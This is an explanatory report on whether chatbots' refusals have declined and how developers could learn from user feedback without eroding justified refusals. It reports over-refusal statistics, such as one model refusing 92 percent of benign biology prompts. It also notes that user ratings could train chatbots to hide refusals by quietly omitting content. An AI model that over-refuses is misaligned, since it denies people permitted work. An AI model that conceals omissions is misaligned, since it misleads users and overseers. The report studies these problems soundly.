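Developers report that their newer chatbots refuse fewer harmless requests, and one independent audit partly supports this. There is less evidence about whether justified refusals have declined. OpenAI has tightened some of its rules and relaxed others. User feedback may have contributed to any decline in refusals, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can all train on it. However, no public data separate its effect from the effects of new policies and other training.

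### An audit that asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia

The most detailed public record covers only the summer of 2025. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that sends the same texts to several models every two weeks and counts the refusals. Most of their 421 topics came from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and 20 were heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics, then sent each model "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page.

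From July to September, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages. GPT-5, released on August 7, refused 1.2 percent. DeepSeek's model refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less, and Dai and colleagues take their result as confirmation.

The confirmation is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4.1 usually gave the length of the page as its reason. Taken at face value, these are technical refusals. They made up 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates are

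GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%

GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

So the two models refused for other reasons about equally often. But some of the refusals that cited length were probably reactions to the subject. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs, calling it both very long and sensitive, yet it repeated longer pages in more than 380 cases. Depending on how many length refusals were really about the subject, the fall in ethical refusals could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 2.7 points.

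The count also leaves out replies in which a model seemed to comply but cut or replaced part of the text. Dai and colleagues found this increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5, so a study that counted partial refusals would have found a smaller improvement. OpenAI had deliberately changed its training in this direction. Its *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the new method, which rewards the most helpful reply that is still safe.

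Almost all of the refusals in this audit were over-refusals, since repeating an encyclopedia article is harmless. The audit can't show whether GPT-5 also became more likely to help someone build a bomb, and it included no requests for sexual role-play or offensive jokes.

Refusals rose on two subjects. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20 percent of them. The samples were very small. The researchers started with ten pages per topic, and GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two pages.

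The models also respond inconsistently. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages on some dates and repeated them on others, so Dai and colleagues sent it some of the abortion pages 100 more times each. It openly refused the page titled "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times, but it never refused a control page about skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it hadn't refused that page in the regular audit. A single test every two weeks can easily miss a change or show one that didn't happen.

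Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. They note that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but they can only guess at a connection. They report no similar check of the Israel pages, so the increase there is less certain.

### Harmful requests need a separate test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses 10 percent of harmless requests and 90 percent of harmful ones. An update that changes these rates to 5 and 80 percent makes it more willing to answer both kinds of request, while one that changes them to 5 and 92 percent makes it better at telling the two kinds apart. An audit that used only harmless requests would give both updates the same score.

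OpenAI reports the second pattern for GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model it released in 2026. According to the company's safety overview, Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The difficult requests in its tests came from real use and from testers trying to provoke harmful replies. However, OpenAI ran and summarized these tests itself, and an average across many kinds of request could hide a decline in one of them.

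Sexual content may have been such an exception a few months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card, or report on training and safety tests, for an August update to ChatGPT. It compares the new models with the previous default model on difficult prompts. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its predecessor in every category of forbidden content except gore and sexual material. OpenAI says it added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotica from reaching users, which suggests that the model did worse on sexual material.

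The test measures the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policy. A model can pass by refusing, or by writing the romantic scene without the sex. A lower score on sexual content therefore means the model more often wrote what the policy forbids, which is a decline in justified refusals. Of the publicly recorded changes, this one most resembles the erosion that feedback pressure would produce. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, released the same day, showed no significant change in its sexual content score.

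Users may hardly have noticed. OpenAI tested the models without its external safeguards, and the added safeguard was meant to catch what the model let through. An independent audit of ChatGPT would measure the model and the safeguard together, so it could find a steady refusal rate even while training weakened the model's own refusals. A developer relying on that combined rate could miss the problem until someone used the model without the safeguard.

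These prompts are also unusually hard. OpenAI picked them because its existing models handled them badly, so the scores do not show how often ChatGPT breaks the rules in ordinary use.

### Erotica for adults, stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its written rules on sexual content. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the company relaxed the Model Spec's rules on sexual and violent content and called the change a move away from "AI paternalism". That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. The company missed that date and, after what A Crítica describes as successive postponements, still had not set a new one in September 2026.

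Users had some influence on these decisions that did not come from training on their ratings. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the old model back. A commentator interviewed by Fortune thought the public announcement of adult content might be another signal to users that OpenAI was listening. Permissiveness-seeking users can therefore affect a chatbot by complaining loudly enough to change the policy. But a year later they still did not have what they wanted on erotica, and objections from staff, advisers and investors had more influence.

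OpenAI became stricter with teenagers. In October 2025, it reported that ChatGPT automatically directed anyone it identified as under 18 to a version with less sexual, romantic and violent role-play (OpenAI, 2025). On August 18, 2026, the company launched a fuller teen version. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. Under the rules for these users, the model should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when the role-play is not explicit.

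The launch of the teen version also let outside testers compare ChatGPT before and after a known change. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, then ran them again on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

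The testers also registered accounts as adults and told ChatGPT they were 13. It acknowledged the age, but over many days none of these accounts switched to the teen version. The stricter rules for role-play therefore don't reach every teenager. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it alone controls its results.

OpenAI published its own scores for under-18s for the first time in August. The new models improved on sexual content, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently got worse for adults at the same time. Both results are possible because the company trains the model on additional safety data for teenagers and holds it to a stricter standard with them. These mixed results make it hard to say whether ChatGPT as a whole has become more or less permissive about sex.

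OpenAI also tightened its limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* in late October that some of the new limits apply to users of any age, while under-18s will get less practical information about weapons.

### Grok and Claude

Other developers have also presented fewer refusals as an improvement, for different reasons. When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it advertised that the chatbot would answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. When Anthropic introduced its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said they made fewer unnecessary refusals, and it attributed the refusals of earlier models to a poor understanding of context.

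If Grok's refusal rate fell, it could be answering requests that other developers refuse on principle, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was for Claude to answer requests the company had never meant to forbid. An audit that reported only one overall refusal rate for each chatbot would not distinguish these changes.

### Do the companies train on these conversations?

User feedback could have changed a chatbot's refusals only if the developer used it to train or choose a model. Help pages and published experiments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show that these companies can use feedback this way, and OpenAI's August system card lists material that users provide or generate among its sources of training data.

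None of this shows how much the ratings matter. A developer could take only the requests from its logs, have the model write new replies, and score those with a reward model built on annotators' judgments. Users would then determine which requests the model trains on, but their ratings wouldn't affect which replies are rewarded. OpenAI does not appear to have described the use of feedback in later models as specifically as it described the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data behind the GPT-4o update.

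Filtering could also limit the influence of permissiveness-seeking users. OpenAI runs safety classifiers over its training data to reduce harmful or sensitive content. If the classifiers remove conversations with explicit requests, they also remove any complaints in them about refused sex scenes. However, the company's example is sexual content involving a minor, and it doesn't say whether the classifiers remove erotica about adults.

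OpenAI also tests its models on conversations before releasing them. Some of the August tests used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. In another test, with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that a trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It had also relied on a user trial before the GPT-4o update, but it says this trial looked for undesirable replies, which is safer than asking whether users liked the model.

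### Telling the causes apart

At least five causes could reduce refusals, and each should leave a somewhat different trace:

| Cause | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| Written policy | A sudden change, up or down, on the subjects that the new rules cover |
| Competition for users | Looser rules after users protest or move to a rival |
| Better discrimination | Fewer refusals of harmless requests, with no fewer refusals of harmful ones |
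| Side effects of other training | Fewer refusals even in models trained without user feedback |
| User feedback | Fewer refusals where users complain most, including refusals that the rules still require |

The evidence is clearest for company policy and law as causes. OpenAI announced a new way of handling risky requests with GPT-5, and separate rules for teenagers. DeepSeek's model refused about 31 percent of the pages on subjects that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5. Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which explains this difference far better than user feedback does. If the increases in refusals on Israel and abortion were real, an unannounced policy change could explain them too, whereas pressure from users who dislike refusals would have reduced them.

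But a policy change doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more sexual material that OpenAI still forbade. The company evidently did not want this result, since it added a safeguard against it.

Competition would act mostly through policy, so it may be a reason for the rules more than a rival explanation. Kireyev and Vitorino's market model shows why a developer might gain by refusing less, and xAI's advertising suggests that at least one company thought so. The return of GPT-4o shows that OpenAI responds to users who complain publicly. But OpenAI kept postponing its adult mode while other services offered erotica. Company records in which managers linked a looser rule to the loss of users would be stronger evidence, but none seem to be public.

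OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra support the explanation that chatbots have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It is unclear how long or how widely this has been true, because nobody has published an independent test that repeats the same harmful and harmless requests across several generations of models. User feedback may have contributed to the improvement, since complaints about over-refusals can be useful corrections.

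Experiments have firmly established that fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions that no user has rated can make it refuse less. Such a side effect could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result on sexual content, but so could user feedback, since explicit erotica is a likely subject of complaints about refusals. Luna did not change in the same way, which counts slightly against a cause common to both models, but the two differ in size and OpenAI has not said whether they received the same training. The results for gore make the cause harder to identify, because both models' scores differed significantly from their predecessor's and there are no figures on how often users ask for gore or complain when ChatGPT refuses.

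There is no decisive evidence that user feedback has made chatbots refuse less. Such evidence would be a difference in refusals between two copies of a model trained the same way, except that only one learned from users' ratings. Meta's experiment with hearts came closest, but the changes in refusals were small and could have been due to chance. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published such a comparison for refusals.

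Outsiders could look for a weaker sign in the timing. If feedback were steadily reducing refusals, they should keep falling between policy changes. The audit by Dai and colleagues lasted about three months, too short to test this, and OpenAI changes its rules and models often. It published new versions of the Model Spec in February and October 2025, and lists another update on October 29, 2026, three weeks after new versions of its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models. An auditor would have to repeat the same borderline requests often enough to detect a gradual decline between such changes.

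Even a gradual decline in refusals could be caused by other training, which also continues between policy changes. Feedback would be the more likely cause if the kinds of refusals users had marked down declined fastest, while refusals of equally borderline requests that drew few complaints stayed the same. Only the developers have the ratings needed to make that comparison.

The order of events is clearer for Grok. At launch, before the public had used it, xAI advertised that Grok would answer questions other chatbots rejected. Ratings from Grok's own users therefore cannot have been the original reason for its permissiveness, though they may have reinforced it since.

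## How can developers learn from user feedback without losing justified refusals?

Developers can learn a lot from users' complaints as long as they never use ratings alone to judge whether a refusal was right. This means checking complaints about refusals against the written policy, scoring safety separately from popularity, and testing the chatbot on both harmful and harmless requests after every retraining. All of these methods have weaknesses, and they depend on a prior decision about what the chatbot should refuse, which can't be determined by any training method.

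### Which refusals are worth keeping?

The case for giving way to users is strongest for fiction and humor about invented adults. An adult who reads an explicit story about two made-up adults harms nobody else, and he can buy similar stories in a bookshop. When a chatbot refuses to write one, the company substitutes its taste for his. Some refusals are even less justified. Li and colleagues cite research in which models declined to help people get around rules even when the rules were unjust or absurd.

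Over-refusal can also stop people from doing useful work. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 percent of the benign ones, while DeepSeek R1 refused none of the prompts in the standard test, including the riskier ones. A biologist who needs an answer therefore has a reason to switch to a model with hardly any limits, whose answers the stricter developer can't control.

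The first reason to keep refusals that users complain about is to protect children. Letting adults decide for themselves requires the developer to know which users are adults. Some children will get whatever the chatbot writes for adults until age checks work better than ChatGPT's did in outside tests.

Other refusals protect people outside the conversation, and calling a request fiction doesn't remove the harm to them. A sexual story about a real classmate still involves someone who never agreed to it, and bomb instructions work just as well when a character in a novel recites them.

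The argument about dependence is the hardest to judge. Someone who spends every evening with a romantic character may enjoy each scene and still end up lonelier. But people have made similar complaints about novels and video games, and a company that refuses on these grounds overrules an adult about his own life. People can also become attached to a character who never says anything explicit, so refusing erotica may be a poor remedy.

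Counting ratings can't settle these disputes, because the classmate in the story can't rate the chatbot's responses and a 14-year-old's thumbs-up counts as much as an adult's. A company could reasonably ask whether adults should be able to get erotica from a chatbot, but it would need to survey the general public, not just people who had asked for erotica.

Ignoring users doesn't work either, because a company's testers won't think of every harmless request that its chatbot refuses. Users have few other ways to report these mistakes, because the policies Gao and colleagues studied were vague about how users could help with moderation. These refusals mostly inconvenience people who give up easily, since repeating a prompt sometimes works.

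### Telling a correction from an erosion

If a chatbot refuses less after retraining, the developer needs to know whether the retraining corrected over-refusals or removed justified refusals. The developer can test this with paired prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, pairs each harmful prompt in its test set with a benign one on the same topic.

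Refusals of both kinds of prompt can fall together, so it helps to separate how well the model tells them apart from how readily it refuses. Psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime) for this:

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot that refused 90 percent of harmful prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56. The update that changed these rates to 80 and 5 percent lowers d′ slightly to 2.49, so the chatbot tells harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before but refuses less. The update to 92 and 5 percent raises d′ to 3.05.

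Current models still differ widely on some public tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The results for some of these collections were as follows:

| Test set | Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Refusal rates of the six models (%) |
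|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 250 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 1,319 | 6.2 to 32.8 |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 1,187 | 15.2 to 45.2 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmless | 100 | 3.0 to 10.0 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful | 97 | 70.1 to 95.9 |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 191 | 59.7 to 98.4 |

XSTest, an older set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, is now too easy to show much further progress, but FalseReject is still hard enough to be useful.

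JailbreakBench results show why developers need to test models on both harmful and harmless prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 3 percent of the harmless prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10 percent, but Flash also refused fewer of the harmful prompts, 82.5 percent compared with 92.8. Their d′ values, which measure how well each model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, are 2.82 and 2.74, a difference that could easily be chance with so few prompts. Flash seems mainly to refuse less readily, whether or not a prompt is harmful.

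The table counts only refusals the model wrote itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 59.7 percent of the HarmBench prompts, and a separate classifier blocked another 34.6 percent. The classifier also caused about three quarters of the cases in which Opus 5 gave no answer to the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. If users complain about the classifier's blocks, retraining the model won't fix the classifier and may weaken the model's own refusals. The developer should therefore record what stopped each reply before using the complaint.

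It is tempting to combine the two halves of a paired test into a single score, but this can hide a serious failure. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small model called SEAR-1.5B to reason through harmful interpretations of a prompt before giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, one reward encouraged harmful content in the reasoning, up to a limit, and another encouraged safety in the answer. They measured safety as the share of jailbreak attempts that the model resisted, and compliance as the share of harmless prompts that it answered, then combined them:

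score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version trained without the reward for harmful reasoning and 0.910 for one that received both rewards but applied them to the whole output. However, the formula for this combined score favors models with uneven safety and compliance rates. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, with perfect safety and zero compliance. A model with 100 percent safety and 85 percent compliance would narrowly beat one with 92 percent on both. Developers should report the two rates separately, even if they also use a combined score.

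A developer concerned about erotica would need to write its own pairs. If its policy allowed explicit fiction for adults, one pair could contrast a scene between two invented adults with the same scene about a named classmate.

### Checking complaints before training on them

The most direct remedy is to check complaints about refusals against the policy and keep unjustified complaints out of the training data. Peng and colleagues protected justified refusals this way by correcting 572 labels, but the corrections also somewhat reduced recognition of over-refusals.

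Their check covered only negative feedback, so a user's praise for bomb instructions would have stayed in the data as evidence of a good reply. Developers should also check praise for answers to harmful requests, especially since Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for not refusing.

Peng and colleagues read 100 of the finished labels and found few errors. But refusals are so rare in WildChat that a random sample of 100 would probably contain one or none. To check the labels on refusals, a developer has to sample refusals separately and have people who know the policy read them.

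Developers can use the reward model's scores to help decide what else people should read. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs of replies whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half the pairs remained, and the model chose the better reply in 87 percent of them. They suggest sending the closer pairs to a stronger model or human experts. This would catch uncertain cases, but a reward model that has learned to give refusals low scores may rate them far below harmful answers, and those pairs would not be sent for review. People should therefore also read some refusals with very low scores.

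### Keeping safety separate

Checking will miss some bad labels, so many developers also score safety separately from what users like, as Meta did when it trained its assistant on heart reactions. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, but then a high user score can offset a low safety score. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that users rate a forbidden scene 0.9 and a refusal 0.1, while the safety scores are 0.2 for the scene and 1 for the refusal. With equal weights, both replies score 0.55. If the developer gives the user score any more weight, training favors the scene.

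A constraint sets a limit on harm instead. OpenAI mentions one such method, Safe RLHF, in a review of earlier work. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Training tries to maximize

H − λC

where H is the helpfulness reward, C is a separate score for harm, and λ is the weight on harm. If the model's average harm is above the limit, training raises λ, and if it is below the limit, training lowers λ. When replies like the forbidden scene push the average over the limit, λ keeps rising until they no longer pay, however much users like them.

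The limit applies to an average, though, so the chatbot could stay within it even if it stopped refusing a small group of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. A chatbot that refused everything would also stay within the limit. The developer therefore needs to strongly reward helpful answers to harmless prompts and measure harm by subject and by user group.

Separate rewards can also interfere with each other. When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of their two rewards to the whole output, the model soon gave safe answers nearly every time. The reward for harmful reasoning then dominated the rest of training, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the output largely solved the problem. Once a safety reward reaches its maximum, it can no longer counteract a popularity reward that is still rising, so developers should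 keep checking safety throughout training.

### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Many requests have a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. In August 2025, OpenAI published a method called safe-completion training, which it had used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests fully, gives general information without usable detail when the policy restricts the subject, and otherwise refuses with a short reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

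r = h · s

The safety score, s, runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for a fully safe reply, with mild violations in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by refusing clearly and offering a useful alternative. The formula multiplies the two scores, so a reply with an s of 0 scores 0 overall, however helpful it is.

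In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 meters away. OpenAI's older model o3 gave the figures when the request looked like an engineering exercise but refused when the user asked more bluntly how to light the compound. GPT-5 withheld the figures, recommended professional standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

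To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version broke the rules less often than the other version when the user's intent was unclear, and about as often when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

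OpenAI also had reviewers compare the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, without showing them its policy. The reviewers judged 90 percent of the safe-completion replies safe, and 87 percent of those from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other reply in 30 percent. The reviewers had not made the requests themselves, so the result doesn't show that a user who wanted a forbidden scene would be content with a milder one.

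The safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less severe. Discussing a dangerous subject without giving away too much is harder than refusing outright. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar problem with Claude Fable 5.1. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details about safer injection. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the replies it marked down discouraged drug use. Some people would consider safer-injection advice good public health practice, so Anthropic's grades depend on a disputed policy.

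Safe-completion training protects justified refusals only if h rewards them. OpenAI gets h from a reward model that rewards good refusals. If a developer used users' ratings for h instead, the scores from the earlier example would give the refusal a reward of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and the forbidden scene 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so training would favor the scene. To prevent this, the scene's safety score would have to be below about 0.11.

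### Finding users who rate in bad faith

Some users deliberately give misleading feedback, and a developer could try to find them and discard their ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of doing this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They simulated users who labeled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers who labeled everything correctly, and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

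Their most successful method against these trolls works as follows:

1. Split the labeled messages into several parts, and train a classifier on all but one.
2. Use it to predict the labels in the remaining part, then repeat until every part has had a turn.
3. Discard all data from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. Discard the remaining users' individual labels that disagree, and train the final classifier on what is left.

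Without cleaning the data, the final classifier misclassified 31 percent of test messages. Discarding individual labels reduced this to 19 percent, and discarding users entirely reduced it to 23 percent. Doing both reduced it to 12 percent, not far from the 8 percent the researchers achieved by removing exactly the right data. Discarding users entirely did poorly on its own because even trolls label some messages correctly.

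In a sample of 527 messages that people sent in real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3, a safety classifier was also better at finding poor-quality messages when it took into account the same user's other messages.

However, every method failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe. Training without cleaning gave an error rate of 21 percent, and the methods that removed or changed suspicious labels raised it to between 28 and 38 percent. The researchers suspect the classifier couldn't learn what was wrong because its training data had no correct labels for such messages.

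Permissiveness-seeking users may produce similar data without acting in bad faith. If someone asks only for forbidden scenes and likes every one he gets, his feedback gives the model no example of a forbidden scene with a low rating. Few other people ask for such scenes, so there may be hardly any ratings to contradict his.

The method also assumes that most labels are right. If most users mark down justified refusals, the predictions will reflect their dislike, and a user who accepts such refusals will look like the troll. A developer could avoid this by comparing users' ratings with those of trained annotators instead of with each other. But discarding every rating from a user who wants erotica would also remove his valid complaint that the chatbot won't roast a professor who has agreed to it. It would be better to ignore his ratings only on subjects where they conflict with the policy.

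### Limiting heavy users

A developer can limit the influence of heavy users without deciding who is acting in good faith. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users rate 1,000 refusals. Two of them give 800 of the ratings and mark refusals down 90 percent of the time. The other 98 give the remaining 200 ratings and mark refusals down 55 percent of the time. Counting every rating equally gives

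(800 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.55) / 1,000 = 83%

Counting every user equally gives

(2 × 0.90 + 98 × 0.55) / 100 ≈ 56%

The first figure mostly reflects two people's ratings. If none of the other 98 users gave more than ten ratings, capping each user at ten gives a rate of 58 percent, nearly the same as weighting users equally.

Equal weighting removes the distortion but leaves users' general dislike of refusals. If users mark down ordinary answers 20 percent of the time, they still mark down refusals 36 percentage points more often, and a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score refusals lower. Equal weighting also doesn't prevent self-selection. If the chatbot became known for its leniency and half of its users were like the original two, 72.5 percent of refusals would be marked down, even with one vote each.

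A cap also discards information. The 56 percent figure rests almost entirely on 200 ratings, so it is less precise than one based on all 1,000. A novelist who uses the chatbot all day may report dozens of different over-refusals, and a cap of ten would discard most of them. Capping each user's ratings of similar requests, rather than all their ratings, would keep more of these reports. People with several accounts could get around either cap.

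### Making refusals less unpleasant

Better wording might reduce the dislike that remains among ordinary users. In experiments, people minded a refusal less if it gave a reason or offered related help, though they still much preferred an answer. Li and colleagues tested 16 models and found that most refusals were explicit and told users that what they had asked for was wrong. The models softened these refusals mainly by suggesting or providing safer alternatives, and much less by showing consideration for the user's feelings. Li and colleagues warn that blaming users can make them feel ashamed or provoked, especially on sensitive subjects.

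A developer could train the model on refusals that explain the limit without accusing the user, then use ratings from users to choose among them. Because these refusals all withhold the same content, the ratings would affect the style of the refusal but not what the chatbot discloses.

But the candidates must also disclose what they leave out. Participants in the experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues preferred partial compliance, which hides that anything is missing, to open refusals. Ratings alone could train a chatbot to hide its refusals. Users can't complain about omissions they haven't noticed, so satisfaction would rise while the developer lost the complaints that reveal over-refusals. To prevent this, the developer could require every candidate to state that something is missing before counting users' ratings.

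### Testing every new version

A developer that retrains on user feedback should run the same refusal tests on every new version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how to make a reproducible sample of everyday requests. Its researchers took single-message English prompts from WildChat, removed duplicates and very long prompts, and drew 100,000 at random. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3 percent of them, while two other open-weight models refused 2.7 and 4.3 percent. With so many prompts, chance alone would rarely move a model's rate by more than about 0.2 points.

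However, this release of WildChat leaves out prompts that its creators labeled toxic, so the sample contains few requests that a chatbot should refuse. The developer needs a separate set of harmful prompts. It would need about 2,200 prompts for each version, with one reply to each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in justified refusals from 95 to 93 percent.

The wording of the tests has to stay the same too. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent of prompts in the standard test and 87 percent under one alternative framing. The counting method also matters. Jordan found a refusal rate of 33 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini using a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, but 21 percent using AI judges that assessed the whole reply. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered.

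A developer will still have to replace tests that become too easy or out of date. It should then run the older models on the new tests, because their scores from the old tests no longer provide a fair comparison. Anthropic notes that its figures for earlier models differ from those it first published because it regularly updates its evaluations.

The results should show harm and refusals separately. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds that newer GPT and Claude versions refused substantially less than older ones. The study's harm scale puts refusals in the lowest category, so a model can get a low harm score just by refusing often. If its harm score later rises, the developer has to look at the refusal rate to understand why.

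Overall rates can also hide changes in a single subject. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely refused harmless requests and generally performed about as well as earlier models on safety, but that their replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. In tests on computer hacking, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Tests with only one kind of request would have shown only one of these changes.

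The developer should test the model both with and without the finished product's protections. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.7 percent of harmful single-message requests, down from 97.1 percent for Mythos 5. With claude.ai's system prompt, the rate was 99.5 percent, the same as for Fable 5. Anthropic would have missed the decline if it had tested only the claude.ai version.

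Bare prompts aren't enough to split results by user group, because a chatbot that remembers its users could refuse a new user and answer the same request from someone who often asks for erotica. The developer could detect this by running each prompt several times, each time adding the kind of conversation history and stored preferences that a different group has. In the earlier invented example, in which the chatbot mostly stopped refusing 2 percent of its users, a test that imitated those users would reveal the change with a few dozen prompts.

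More subgroups mean more false alarms. Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas. If each area had a 5 percent chance of showing a false decline, and the areas were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

A developer should therefore repeat the test with new prompts in any area that seems to have got worse before it changes the model.

Before training begins, a company should also write down which feedback signal it will use and which test results would stop a release. Votes and message counts can give different results on refusals, so a company that chooses between them afterwards can pick whichever favors the model it already wants to release. For example, it might commit in advance not to release a new version that loses more than one point of justified refusals in any policy area, however much users like that version.
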